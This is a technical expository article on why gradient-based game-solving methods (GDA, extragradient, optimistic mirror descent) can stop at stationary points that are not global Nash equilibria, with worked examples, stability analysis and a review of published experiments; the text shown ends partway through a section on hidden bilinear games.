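# Why simultaneous gradient descent, optimistic mirror descent and extragradient stop at points that are not global equilibria

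## Games, stationary points and the three update rules

Simultaneous gradient descent, extragradient and optimistic mirror descent are iterative methods for finding an equilibrium of a game whose players choose numbers from a continuous range. At each step, every player computes the slope of its own loss and uses it to adjust its choice. The methods became prominent in machine learning through generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network, the generator, produces artificial data and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from real data. Adversarial training is a similar game, in which a classifier trains against an opponent that adds harmful noise to its inputs. The losses in such games are rarely convex, so the methods can stop at a point where some player could still lower its loss by changing its own choice by a large enough amount.

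### The game and its gradient field

In the set-up of Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, there are n players. Player i controls a vector xᵢ and has a smooth loss fᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ), which depends on everybody's choice. The joint strategy z = (x₁, …, xₙ) collects all the choices. Each player differentiates its own loss with respect to its own variables only, and stacking the results gives the joint gradient field

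V(z) = (−∇₁f₁(z), …, −∇ₙfₙ(z)).

With the minus signs, V points in the direction in which each player's own loss falls fastest. Some authors use the opposite sign.

Much of the theory concerns two players with opposed interests. A single function f(x, y) is then the loss of the x-player, who minimises it, and the gain of the y-player, who maximises it. This is a zero-sum game, and its field is

V(x, y) = (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y).

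When one agent minimises one function, V is the downhill direction of that function, and every sufficiently small step lowers it. In a game, there may be no function that all the players' steps lower together. Mazumdar and colleagues stress this difference because a game's vector field can have closed orbits, which are impossible in a gradient flow.

### Stationary points and equilibria

A stationary point is a joint strategy z* with V(z*) = 0. If the players face constraints, the condition becomes V(z*)·(z − z*) ≤ 0 for every feasible z, so no player can lower their own loss to first order by a small feasible move. This condition is a variational inequality, and *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) used it to apply older optimisation theory to GAN training.

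A global Nash equilibrium is a joint strategy from which no player can lower its loss by any change of its own strategy, however large, while the others stay put. In symbols, with x₋ᵢ for the choices of everyone except player i,

fᵢ(xᵢ*, x₋ᵢ*) ≤ fᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ*) for every xᵢ and every player i.

At a local Nash equilibrium, the same inequality need only hold for xᵢ in some neighbourhood of xᵢ*. Ratliff, Burden and Sastry (2014), in *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games*, gave tests for local Nash equilibria that use derivatives only at the point being tested. At any local Nash equilibrium without constraints, V is zero and each player's loss has non-negative curvature in that player's own variables. Conversely, if V is zero and this curvature is strictly positive for every player, the point is a strict local Nash equilibrium. In the zero-sum case, strictly positive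 curvature for both players means that f curves upwards in x and downwards in y.

So every global Nash equilibrium is a local one, and every local one is a stationary point. Neither statement holds in reverse, as a single loss curve can show. Take the zero-sum game

f(x, y) = 3x⁴ − 4x³ − 12x² − y².

The maximiser does best at y = 0 whatever x is, so only the minimiser's loss at y = 0 matters. That loss has a local minimum of −5 at x = −1, a local maximum of 0 at x = 0 and a global minimum of −32 at x = 2. Its slope, 12x(x + 1)(x − 2), is zero at all three points. Any small change in x from 0 lowers the loss, so (0, 0) is stationary but is neither a local nor a global equilibrium. Any small change in x from −1 raises the loss, but a jump to x = 2 would lower it by 27, so (−1, 0) is a local Nash equilibrium but not a global one. The only global Nash equilibrium is (2, 0). Gradient descent with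 small steps converges to x = −1 from moderate starting points left of zero and to x = 2 from those right of zero.

The players in this example do not affect each other's best choice. In most games they do, and the curve one player faces changes shape whenever another player moves. In *Global Nash Equilibrium in Non-convex Multi-player Game*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) plotted such a payoff surface for a two-player game with a type of loss that occurs in robust network training. The global equilibrium on that surface is again distinct from other stationary points.

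A nonconvex game may have no equilibrium to find. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give the example f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Its stationary points lie on the lines where x + y is an odd multiple of π/2. On each line the curvature in x equals the curvature in y, either +1 or −1, whereas an equilibrium needs f not to curve downwards in x and not to curve upwards in y. One of the two players can therefore always gain by a small move. (For games in which the minimiser moves first, the same paper proposes a looser local solution, the local minimax point.)

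Other games have a continuum of equilibria. Ratliff and colleagues describe two people in adjoining rooms who set their heating, with losses u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. Each person's best reply is to match the other's setting, so every point on the line u₁ = u₂ is a global Nash equilibrium. Multiplying the coupling term in one person's loss by any number other than 1 leaves (0, 0) as the only equilibrium.

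Checking whether a point is a global equilibrium is harder than checking derivatives. *Extragradient with player sampling for faster Nash equilibrium finding* (Jelassi, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure for convex games that adds up the most each player could gain by changing only its own strategy. The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Computing it requires minimising each player's loss over that player's whole strategy space, which is routine for convex losses. For general nonconvex losses, finding a global equilibrium is NP-hard, because ordinary nonconvex minimisation is a special case.

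### Three senses of "not global"

The phrase "not a global equilibrium" covers three situations that call for different remedies. A point may be a non-equilibrium, where the gradients vanish but some player could gain by an arbitrarily small move, as at the hilltop above. It may be a local equilibrium, like the shallow valley, where some player could gain, but only by a large move. Or it may be an inferior equilibrium, which is a global Nash equilibrium but leaves every player worse off than another equilibrium would.

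The Stag Hunt is the standard example of a game with an inferior equilibrium. Two hunters earn 5 each if both hunt stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 4 and the stag hunter nothing. Both hunting hare is a global Nash equilibrium, since a hunter who switches alone drops from 2 to 0, yet both would prefer the stag equilibrium. In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated how often replicator dynamics reaches each equilibrium. Under this continuous-time rule, the probability of an action grows in proportion to its advantage over the player's current average payoff. When starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, 73.64% of starting points lead to both hunting hare and 26.36% to both hunting stag. Against a partner who flips a coin, hare earns 3 on average and stag earns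 2.5, so hare is the safer choice when the partner is unpredictable.

In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) asked whether gradient descent selects better equilibria than replicator dynamics in potential games, where one shared function tracks every player's incentive to deviate. In a restricted class of these games, they found that gradient descent has the advantage exactly when the safer equilibrium also has the highest payoff, which is not the case in the Stag Hunt. This is a problem of selecting among correct solutions, and it cannot arise in a zero-sum game because no outcome is worse for both players than another. What follows is mainly about the other two failures, which can arise in zero-sum games.

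### The three update rules

Let a > 0 be the step size and zₜ the joint strategy after t steps. Simultaneous gradient descent moves every player at once along the current field:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a V(zₜ).

In a zero-sum game this is gradient descent-ascent (GDA). Extragradient (EG) takes a trial step to a point wₜ, measures the field there, and applies that measurement from the original point:

wₜ = zₜ + a V(zₜ)
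zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a V(wₜ).

The trial point approximates the next iterate, zₜ₊₁. EG therefore approximates the implicit rule zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a V(zₜ₊₁), which is more stable but generally requires solving an equation at every step.

EG computes two gradients per player per step. The optimistic gradient method (OGDA) computes one and reuses the previous one:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + 2a V(zₜ) − a V(zₜ₋₁).

The OGDA update, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a V(zₜ) + a [V(zₜ) − V(zₜ₋₁)], is a gradient step plus a correction that extrapolates the field's last change to the next step. Without constraints, OGDA is equivalent to a version of EG whose trial step, wₜ = zₜ + a V(wₜ₋₁), uses the field stored from the previous trial point. The update is still zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + a V(wₜ). Combining the two equations gives wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + 2a V(wₜ) − a V(wₜ₋₁), which is OGDA for the trial points.

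Korpelevich published extragradient in 1976, and Popov devised the one-gradient variant. Researchers in online learning rediscovered the variant around 2012 and 2013, and Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues then applied it to GANs in *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017). *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) describes all of these rules in a common notation, as noisy or corrected versions of the same differential equation, dz/dt = V(z).

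Optimistic mirror descent (OMD) is the same optimistic idea with a different notion of distance. A mirror map is a strongly convex function h from which one builds the Bregman divergence

D(p, z) = h(p) − h(z) − ∇h(z)·(p − z),

the gap between h at p and the tangent to h drawn at z. A mirror step from z along a direction v goes to the feasible point p that minimises D(p, z) − a v·p. It trades progress along v against distance from z. With h(z) = ½‖z‖² the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance, and the mirror step is an ordinary gradient step followed by projection onto the feasible set. For probabilities a common choice is the entropic map h(z) = Σ zⱼ log zⱼ. Its mirror step multiplies each probability zⱼ by exp(a vⱼ) and rescales the results to sum to one, a rule known as multiplicative weights.

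The name "optimistic mirror descent" (OMD) refers to different methods in different papers. Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, use it for the two-gradient method that Nemirovski had called mirror-prox, which is extragradient with a mirror map. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues use it for the one-gradient rule, which is what OMD means here.

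### Why the methods stop, and when stopping is harmless

At a point where V(z) = 0, GDA leaves z unchanged. EG's trial step has length zero, so EG evaluates V again at the same point, gets zero, and also leaves z unchanged. OGDA's update also depends on the previous strategies, so Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, treat the current and previous strategies together as its state. This state doesn't change when both equal the same stationary point.

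The converse also holds, with a condition on the step size for EG. GDA stays at z only if a V(z) = 0, and OGDA only if 2a V(z) − a V(z) = 0, which also requires V(z) = 0. EG stays at z exactly when the field is zero at the trial point. Suppose the field changes by at most L times the distance moved. Over the trial step it then changes by at most aL‖V(z)‖, which is too little to cancel a non-zero V(z) if aL < 1. For small steps, then, the unconstrained resting points of all three methods are exactly the stationary points. The update formulas don't depend on loss values far away or distinguish a local minimum from a local maximum. Whether nearby play moves towards or away from a resting point is a separate question of stability.

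In a convex-concave game, where f is convex in x for each fixed y and concave in y for each fixed x, every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium. A convex function with zero gradient at a point has its global minimum there, so the minimiser cannot improve by moving, and the same argument applies to the maximiser. With n players, it is enough that each player's loss is convex in that player's own variables. This equivalence is why so much work on convex games computes equilibria by solving for stationary points.

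The entropic mirror map creates an exception, because it can hold play near boundary points that are not stationary even when the problem is convex. Chen, Li and So (2024), in *Spurious Stationarity and Hardness Results for Bregman Proximal-Type Algorithms*, show this with a single decision-maker who minimises −x₁ over non-negative x₁ and x₂ that sum to one. The only solution is (1, 0). Each entropic step of size a multiplies the ratio x₁/x₂ by eᵃ, so at (0, 1) the ratio stays zero. From a ratio of one in a billion, with a = 0.1, x₁ takes 208 steps to overtake x₂, whereas Euclidean projected gradient descent with the same step size moves from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in 20 steps.

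The delay grows without limit as the starting point gets closer to the wrong end, although in this example any start with x₁ > 0 eventually reaches the solution. For feasible sets bounded by flat faces and a class of mirror maps that includes the entropic one, Chen, Li and So proved that every non-stationary corner can delay the iterates in this way. They also built a nonconvex problem in which the entropic method moves towards such a point from an ordinary interior start and lingers there, while the Euclidean method moves towards the global minimum. An entropic method that has almost stopped moving may therefore not even be near a stationary point.

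### The bilinear game f = xy

In a convex-concave game, a method can stop only at a global equilibrium, but it may not stop at all. The game f(x, y) = xy is linear in each player's variable, hence convex-concave, and its only stationary point is the equilibrium (0, 0). The field V(x, y) = (−y, x) is always at right angles to the line from the origin to (x, y), so a point moving continuously along the field traces a circle around the origin.

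GDA takes straight steps along the tangent, and a tangent step leaves the circle outwards:

x′ = x − ay, y′ = y + ax
x′² + y′² = (1 + a²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms −2axy and +2axy cancel. With a = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so the distance doubles about every 140 steps. A smaller step size slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

For EG the trial point is (x − ay, y + ax), and the field there is (−y − ax, x − ay). Applying it from the original point gives

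x′ = (1 − a²)x − ay, y′ = (1 − a²)y + ax
x′² + y′² = [(1 − a²)² + a²](x² + y²) = (1 − a² + a⁴)(x² + y²).

The factor is below 1 whenever a < 1. With a = 0.1 it is 0.9901, so about 140 steps halve the distance. From (1, 0), one GDA step leads to (1, 0.1), slightly farther from the origin, and one EG step leads to (0.99, 0.1), slightly closer to it. EG moves closer because its x-update and y-update contain the extra terms −a²x and −a²y, which pull towards the origin. These terms appear only because EG evaluates the field at the look-ahead point, where the field's direction is different.

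OGDA converges nearly as fast as extragradient with half the gradients per step. If we write the pair (x, y) as the complex number w = x + iy, the field becomes iw and the update becomes wₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2ai)wₜ − ai wₜ₋₁. Its solutions are linear combinations of powers of the two roots of λ² − (1 + 2ai)λ + ai = 0. For a < ½, the larger root has squared modulus (1 + √(1 − 4a²))/2, which is below 1. At a = 0.1 this is about 0.9899, and the squared distance eventually shrinks by that factor at each step.

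Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the last iterate of OMD converges for bilinear games in general, f(x, y) = xᵀAy for a matrix A, and *Interaction Matters* (2018) established an exponential rate when A is square and has full rank. Convergence of the last iterate matters in practice because the alternative has a guarantee that doesn't extend to neural networks. Averaging all past strategies can counter cycling in convex-concave games if the strategies stay bounded, but the guarantee for the average depends on convexity, which the losses of neural networks lack. Averaging can still be useful without that guarantee, and Gidel and colleagues proposed it for GANs alongside extrapolation, their name for EG's trial step.

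Experiments supported the change of method. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues trained a minimal GAN whose generator had only to learn the mean of a normal distribution, which was (3, 4). Gradient descent cycled around the mean, while OMD converged to it. Adding momentum, a gradient penalty or extra discriminator steps to gradient descent reduced the cycling but did not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Gidel and colleagues used extrapolation and averaging and reported gains of 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier published result on two common measures of image quality. These gains are modest and do not show that the trained networks had reached any kind of equilibrium.

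In the game xy, the only stationary point is the equilibrium, so a method that is more strongly attracted to stationary points is better. A nonconvex game can also have stationary points that are only local equilibria or not equilibria at all, and the same update rules stop there too. Which of these points do the three methods approach, and does the correction that stops the spiraling in xy also attract play to more points that are not global equilibria?

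## 2018: which stationary points attract each method

Daskalakis and Panageas studied GDA and OGDA in zero-sum games by examining what one update does to a small error near a stationary point. They found that, apart from one borderline case, every local Nash equilibrium attracts GDA, but so do some stationary points that are not equilibria. Every point that attracts GDA also attracts OGDA if the step size is small enough. OGDA also has other attractors, some of which are not equilibria.

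### The stability tests

Near a stationary point z*, the field V satisfies V(z) ≈ Je, where e = z − z* is the error and J is the Jacobian of V at z*, the matrix of its first derivatives. In a zero-sum game with one variable per player, let A be the curvature of f in x, B its curvature in y, and C the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y. The rows of J are then (−A, −C) and (C, B).

An eigenvalue of J is a number μ, possibly complex, for which Jv = μv for some non-zero vector v. Its real part measures how strongly the field pushes an error along v outwards (if positive) or inwards (if negative), and its imaginary part measures how fast the field rotates the error around z*. Each method's update rule determines its effect on the error in terms of r = aμ, the step size times the eigenvalue.

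- GDA turns e into e + aJe, so it multiplies the error by 1 + r.
- EG's trial step turns e into (1 + r)e. The field there is μ(1 + r)e, and applying it from the original point gives e + r(1 + r)e. The multiplier is 1 + r + r².
- OGDA gives eₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2r)eₜ − r eₜ₋₁. An error that grows or shrinks by a constant factor m must satisfy m² − m(1 + 2r) + r = 0.

OGDA's equation has two roots, ½(1 + 2r ± √(1 + 4r²)). For small r, one root is close to r, and its contribution dies out within a few steps. The other is 1 + r + r² − r⁴ plus smaller terms, which differs from EG's multiplier only in terms of order r⁴ and higher. EG and OGDA therefore behave almost identically near a stationary point.

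A point attracts all nearby starts if every multiplier has modulus below 1, and is unstable if any multiplier has modulus above 1. If the largest modulus is exactly 1, the linear test is inconclusive, but Daskalakis and Panageas still call the point "stable". Stability can depend on the step size, so they call a point GDA-stable or OGDA-stable only if it is stable at all sufficiently small step sizes.

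Writing μ = p + iq shows where the methods part ways:

For GDA, |1 + r|² = 1 + 2ap + a²(p² + q²). For EG, |1 + r + r²|² = 1 + 2ap + a²(3p² − q²) + terms in a³ and a⁴.

For small a, the term 2ap dominates, so both methods approach the point if p is negative for every eigenvalue and leave it if p is positive for any eigenvalue. The methods differ when p = 0 and the field only rotates the error. GDA's squared multiplier is then 1 + a²q², so GDA spirals outwards, while EG's is 1 − a²q² + a⁴q⁴, so EG spirals inwards if a|q| < 1. In the game f = xy, p = 0 and q = ±1.

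Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, worked out the exact conditions at any step size. OGDA converges locally, at an exponential rate, exactly when every eigenvalue satisfies |r| < 1 and

|r|²(3|r|² − 1) < 2 Re(r)(2|r|² − 1),

where Re(r) is the real part of r. If Re(r) is zero or negative and r is non-zero with modulus below 1/√3, about 0.577, the left side is negative and the right side is not, so the condition holds. For EG, the same sign condition suffices whenever 0 < |r| < 1.

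### Why almost no starting point leads to an unstable point

An unstable point can still be the limit of exceptional paths. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a single agent who minimises x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2 by gradient descent. The function has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a saddle point at (0, 0), where it curves upwards in x and downwards in y. With small steps, gradient descent converges to the saddle from any start on the x-axis, because y stays at zero. From any other start, if it converges, it converges to a minimum. The x-axis has zero area, so a start drawn at random from a region of the plane has zero probability of lying on it.

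Lee and colleagues proved a general version for any smooth update map g whose Jacobian is invertible everywhere. Near an unstable fixed point, g stretches errors in at least one direction. The stable manifold theorem implies that all paths that stay near the point forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space. Such a surface has measure zero, meaning zero area in the plane and zero volume in higher dimensions.

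A path that converges from far away must enter the neighbourhood at some step T and stay there, so from step T onwards it lies on the surface. Its starting point is therefore in the set of points that T updates carry onto the surface. Because g has an invertible Jacobian, it cannot flatten a region of positive volume onto a surface, so this set also has measure zero. The union of these sets over all T has measure zero too, because a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. The same argument applies to a continuum of unstable points, because countably many neighbourhoods cover them.

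The proof doesn't require g to lower a function, so it also applies to games, provided each method's Jacobian is invertible. Suppose again that the field changes by at most L times the distance moved. The Jacobian for GDA is I + aJ, where I is the identity matrix, and it is invertible if a < 1/L. The Jacobian for EG is I + aJ(w)(I + aJ(z)), where w is the trial point, and it is invertible if aL(1 + aL) < 1, which means aL < 0.618. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) used the theorem this way in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, for a version of EG with different step sizes for the two players.

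For OGDA, Daskalakis and Panageas also assumed that the Hessian of f, its matrix of second derivatives, is invertible everywhere, because the map from one pair of strategies (zₜ, zₜ₋₁) to the next has an invertible Jacobian only where the Hessian is invertible at zₜ₋₁. Their theorem concerns random pairs of starting strategies. Implementations often begin with two equal strategies, but such pairs have measure zero among all pairs, so the theorem does not strictly cover them.

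Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, showed that the Jacobian of g need only be invertible at almost every point, and they dropped the requirement that gradients change at a bounded rate. They also gave an example that shows why some condition is necessary. Their function equals (x₁² − x₂²)/2 within distance 1 of the origin, which makes the origin a saddle, and (x₁² + x₂²)/2 beyond distance 2. Gradient descent with step size 1 sends every point of the outer region, which has infinite area, to the origin in a single step, even though the origin is unstable.

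### Local Nash, GDA-stable, OGDA-stable

The avoidance results reduce the question of typical limits to a question about which points are stable. For zero-sum games, Daskalakis and Panageas proved two inclusions, the first of which excludes the borderline case of purely rotating errors:

local Nash equilibria ⊂ GDA-stable points ⊂ OGDA-stable points.

At a local Nash equilibrium, A ≥ 0 and B ≤ 0. For an error e = (u, v), the outward component of the field is proportional to

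e·Je = −Au² + Bv² ≤ 0,

because the terms −Cuv and +Cuv cancel. The players' interaction can rotate an error but cannot push it outwards, so no eigenvalue of J has a positive real part. The argument is the same with several variables per player. If no eigenvalue has real part zero either, all the real parts are negative and GDA converges from nearby for small enough steps. Daskalakis and Panageas call this condition "non-imaginary". Every strict local Nash equilibrium meets it, while the equilibrium of f = xy does not.

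Every GDA-stable point is also OGDA-stable when a < 1/(2L). Daskalakis and Panageas derived OGDA's quadratic from the two methods' characteristic polynomials, then used Mathematica to verify that its roots never exceed modulus 1 when GDA is stable. The condition from Zhang and colleagues gives a shorter proof. If |1 + r| < 1, then r has a negative real part, and a < 1/(2L) ensures |r| < ½, which is within OGDA's limit of 0.577. Zhang and colleagues also showed that, for small enough steps, EG converges locally wherever GDA does.

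Outside zero-sum games, a strict Nash equilibrium can repel all three methods. Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025) give an example in *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*, where the two players have losses x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. Each loss is convex in its own player's variable, so the only stationary point, (0, 0), is a global Nash equilibrium. But J has the rows (−2, −3) and (−3, −2), with eigenvalues 1 and −5. GDA multiplies an error of the form (u, −u) by 1 + a at every step, and EG multiplies it by 1 + a + a². These errors grow because the interaction terms do not cancel as they would in a zero-sum game. GDA here is ordinary gradient descent on x² + y² + 3xy, which has a saddle at the origin. By the avoidance theorem, GDA with small steps does not converge to the game's only equilibrium from almost any starting point.

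### A point that attracts all three methods

Both inclusions are strict, and two quadratic games used by Daskalakis and Panageas show how. Take

f₁(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy.

The only stationary point is (0, 0). The maximiser is at the top of its payoff curve there, but the minimiser is at the top of its loss curve: with y = 0, moving from x = 0 to x = 2 lowers the loss by 0.5, and larger moves lower it further. The origin is therefore not a local Nash equilibrium. (Whether it is a solution in a different sense depends on whether the players move together or in turn.)

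The rows of J are (0.25, −0.6) and (0.6, −1). Its eigenvalues, −0.2 and −0.55, are both negative, so the origin attracts GDA. With a = 0.1, GDA multiplies the error along J's two eigenvectors by 0.98 and 0.945 at each step. EG's factors are 0.9804 and 0.948, and OGDA's dominant factors are almost the same.

The point (4, 3), which lies in the direction of the eigenvalue −0.2, shows how this happens. The field there is (−0.8, −0.6), so one GDA step with a = 0.1 leads to (3.92, 2.94), directly towards the origin. If y were fixed at 0, the minimiser's gradient step would move x away from zero. At y = 3, the coupling term 0.6xy reverses the sign of the slope in x, and x moves towards zero instead. Because y shrinks along with x, the sign stays reversed as both approach the origin. The minimiser therefore ends at a point where any small change in x would improve its result if y stayed fixed.

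### A point that attracts only the look-ahead methods

The game that separates OGDA from GDA is

f₂(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy.

Here the minimiser is at a local minimum of its loss at the origin, as it should be, but the maximiser is at a local minimum of its payoff, so any move by the maximiser would raise the payoff. J has rows (−1, −4) and (4, 1) and eigenvalues ±i√15, or about ±3.87i. The curvature in x shrinks errors at the same rate as the curvature in y grows them. The strong coupling keeps turning one player's error into the other's, so the error rotates and the two effects cancel over each full rotation.

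With a = 0.05, the multiplier has modulus √1.0375, or about 1.019, for GDA, about 0.982 for EG and about 0.980 for OGDA. The distance from the origin fluctuates slightly within each turn, but after 100 steps it has grown roughly sixfold under GDA and shrunk to about a sixth of its initial value under EG.

EG moves inward for the same reason as in the game xy. It adds the term a²J²e to the GDA step. In this game J² is −15 times the identity matrix, so the added term is −15a²e, a direct pull towards the stationary point. The pull comes from the rotation and is the same whether or not that point is an equilibrium. In f₂, it brings the players to a point where the maximiser could do better by moving away.

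The look-ahead methods gain very few wrong attractors when steps are vanishingly small, because the two curvatures must then balance exactly, but they gain more at the step sizes people use. Suppose the term y²/2 in f₂ becomes 0.55y², which makes the maximiser's position slightly worse. The eigenvalues become approximately 0.05 ± 3.86i, so the origin is now unstable for all three methods by the small-step definition. Yet EG with a = 0.05 still converges to it, multiplying the distance by about 0.985 per step, and leaves it only if the step size is below about 0.007. OGDA also converges to the origin at a = 0.05.

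The same effect makes these methods useful. The game f = x²/20 − y²/20 + 4xy has a true equilibrium at the origin, with weak curvature and eigenvalues −0.1 ± 4i. GDA converges to it only with step sizes below about 0.0125, whereas EG converges with any step size up to about 0.25. In general, looking ahead makes a point attracting if the real parts of its eigenvalues are small compared with aq²/2. This condition does not depend on whether each player's own curvature has the right sign.

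Zhang and colleagues showed that making EG's trial step longer than its final step can further enlarge the set of attractors. With the trial step held fixed, shortening the final step never destabilises a stationary point where the method was already exponentially stable, and it can stabilise others. Their theorem applies to every stationary point, including those that are not equilibria.

*Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2023) showed that errors rarely just rotate around a local Nash equilibrium unless the players' own curvature is zero. It proved that, for any fixed non-zero curvature at an equilibrium, almost every interaction matrix gives eigenvalues that make errors shrink under small enough GDA steps. One example adds curvature to a single variable of the bilinear game xᵀPy, with P drawn at random. GDA with small steps typically converged,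 at a rate proportional to the added curvature when that curvature was small. GDA therefore converges at most local equilibria with some curvature, but it may need very small steps. The practical reasons to use EG and OGDA at such points are speed and a wider choice of step sizes.

### The experiments with 10,000 starting points

Stability tests identify the attractors but not how many starting points lead to each. To measure this, Daskalakis and Panageas combined their two quadratics into one polynomial with several stationary points and ran GDA and OGDA from 10,000 random starting points with x and y both between −5 and 5.

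The formula they printed does not match their results. In the conference version, as in the preprint, Daskalakis and Panageas define the function as f₁(x, y)(x − 1)²(y − 1)² + f₂(x, y)x²y². This gives the value 5 and a non-zero gradient at (1, 1), where their table lists a stationary point with value 0. The function

f(x, y) = f₁(x − 1, y − 1)x²y² + f₂(x, y)(x − 1)²(y − 1)²

agrees with all five stationary points in the table, including their values and stability. It behaves like f₂ near (0, 0) and like f₁ near (1, 1). Near (1, 0) it is approximately (x − 1)²/2 − y²/2, which makes that point a strict local Nash equilibrium.

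| Stationary point | Position of the players | Attracts GDA | Attracts OGDA | GDA runs ending there | OGDA runs ending there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Local Nash equilibrium | Yes | Yes | 78% | 35.4% |
| (1, 1) | Minimiser at a local maximum of its loss | Yes | Yes | 19% | 29% |
| (0, 0) | Maximiser at a local minimum of its payoff | No | Yes | 0% | 25.8% |
| (0, 1) | Both players at the wrong extreme | No | No | 0% | 0% |
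| (0.3301, 0.3357) | Minimiser at a local maximum of its loss | No | No | 0% | 0% |
| No convergence | | | | 3% | 9.8% |

OGDA ended at a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium in 54.8% of runs, against 19% for GDA. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error is at most about half a percentage point, so chance does not explain the gap. No run ended at an unstable point, which is what the avoidance theorem would suggest. The 2018 form of the theorem does not strictly apply to this polynomial, however, because the polynomial's gradient changes at an unbounded rate. Its Hessian is also not invertible at every point, since the determinant is −15 at (0, 0) and about 1.6 at (0.3301, 0.3357) and must be zero somewhere in between. The weaker condition of Musat and Boumal does hold, because the determinant of each update's Jacobian in a polynomial game is a polynomial, and a polynomial that is not zero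 everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero.

The additional attractor at (0, 0) accounts for only 25.8 of the 42.6 points by which OGDA's share of runs at the local Nash equilibrium is lower than GDA's. The other 16.8 points come from more runs ending at (1, 1), which attracts both methods, and more runs not converging. These changes must come from the paths the methods take before they get close to a stationary point, which the linear tests do not describe.

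Those paths probably depend on the step size, which Daskalakis and Panageas do not report for these runs. The polynomial is very steep near the edge of the square. At (−5, −5) its slope in x is about −87,000, so a GDA step with a = 0.001 would move x by about 87 units. The percentages come from one constructed function, one square of starting points and one unknown step size, so they show that OGDA can reach a local Nash equilibrium much less often than GDA, but not that it usually does.

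A second experiment in the same paper had the opposite result. Each player controlled five variables, and the function was

f(x, y) = p(x, y) Σ(xᵢ³ + yᵢ³) + Σ(xᵢ² − yᵢ²),

where p is a polynomial of degree 3 with random coefficients between −1 and 1. The first term has no effect on the second derivatives at the origin, so the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium whatever p is. From 10,000 random starts, 87% of OGDA runs and 79.3% of GDA runs converged to it. Daskalakis and Panageas took this as a sign that OGDA's region of attraction was somewhat larger. They did not report where the other runs ended, so the comparison does not show which method reached more wrong points.

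The stability tests give no reason to expect this difference. Every eigenvalue at the origin is −2, so there is no rotation to correct, and both methods converge to the origin from nearby points when the step size is small. OGDA's advantage must again have arisen farther away, where the path from the starting point determines which attractor a run reaches.

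## 2019: how the starting point can put the equilibrium out of reach

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studied a class of zero-sum games in which the starting point limits which strategies each player can reach. From some starting points, gradient descent-ascent circles the equilibrium, and from others it converges to a point that does not solve the game. In games from control theory, by contrast, every stationary point is a global Nash equilibrium, but simultaneous gradient descent can move away from the equilibrium.

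### Players who control parameters instead of outputs

A GAN's generator does not choose its output directly. It chooses network weights, and a nonlinear function turns the weights into an output. Hidden bilinear games isolate this feature. The minimiser controls a vector θ and the maximiser a vector φ, and smooth functions turn these into two numbers between 0 and 1, f(θ) and g(φ). Each number is the probability with which that player picks the first of two actions in an ordinary matrix game. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

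r(θ, φ) = v (f(θ) − p)(g(φ) − q),

where v, p and q depend only on the payoff matrix, v is not zero, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the players could choose f and g directly, this would be the game xy with its centre moved to (p, q). Any parameters with f(θ) = p and g(φ) = q form a global Nash equilibrium, because when one player's output has its equilibrium value, the other player's output has no effect on the payoff. But the payoff is generally nonconvex in θ and nonconcave in φ, so there can be other stationary points.

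With infinitely small steps, GDA becomes

dθ/dt = −v (g(φ) − q) ∇f(θ)
dφ/dt = v (f(θ) − p) ∇g(φ).

The opponent affects the equation for θ only through the factor −v(g(φ) − q). This factor can change θ's speed or reverse its direction, but θ always moves directly up or down the slope of f. It therefore stays on the path that gradient ascent on f would trace through θ's starting point, extended in both directions. Let ρ(s) be that path, with dρ/ds = ∇f(ρ) and ρ(0) = θ(0). Then θ(t) = ρ(s(t)), where s(t) is the integral of −v(g(φ) − q) from time 0 to time t. Differentiating ρ(s(t)) gives back the equation for θ.

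f rises strictly along the path, at the rate ‖∇f‖², and θ cannot pass a point where the slope is zero. The starting point therefore determines the open interval of values that f can take. Suppose θ is a single number that starts on a slope between a valley floor, where f is 0.05, and a peak, where f is 0.4. Then f stays between 0.05 and 0.4, even if it equals 0.5 a short distance beyond the valley. The same holds for φ and g. Flokas and colleagues call a start "safe" if neither player begins at a stationary point of its own function and both equilibrium values, p and q, lie in the reachable intervals.

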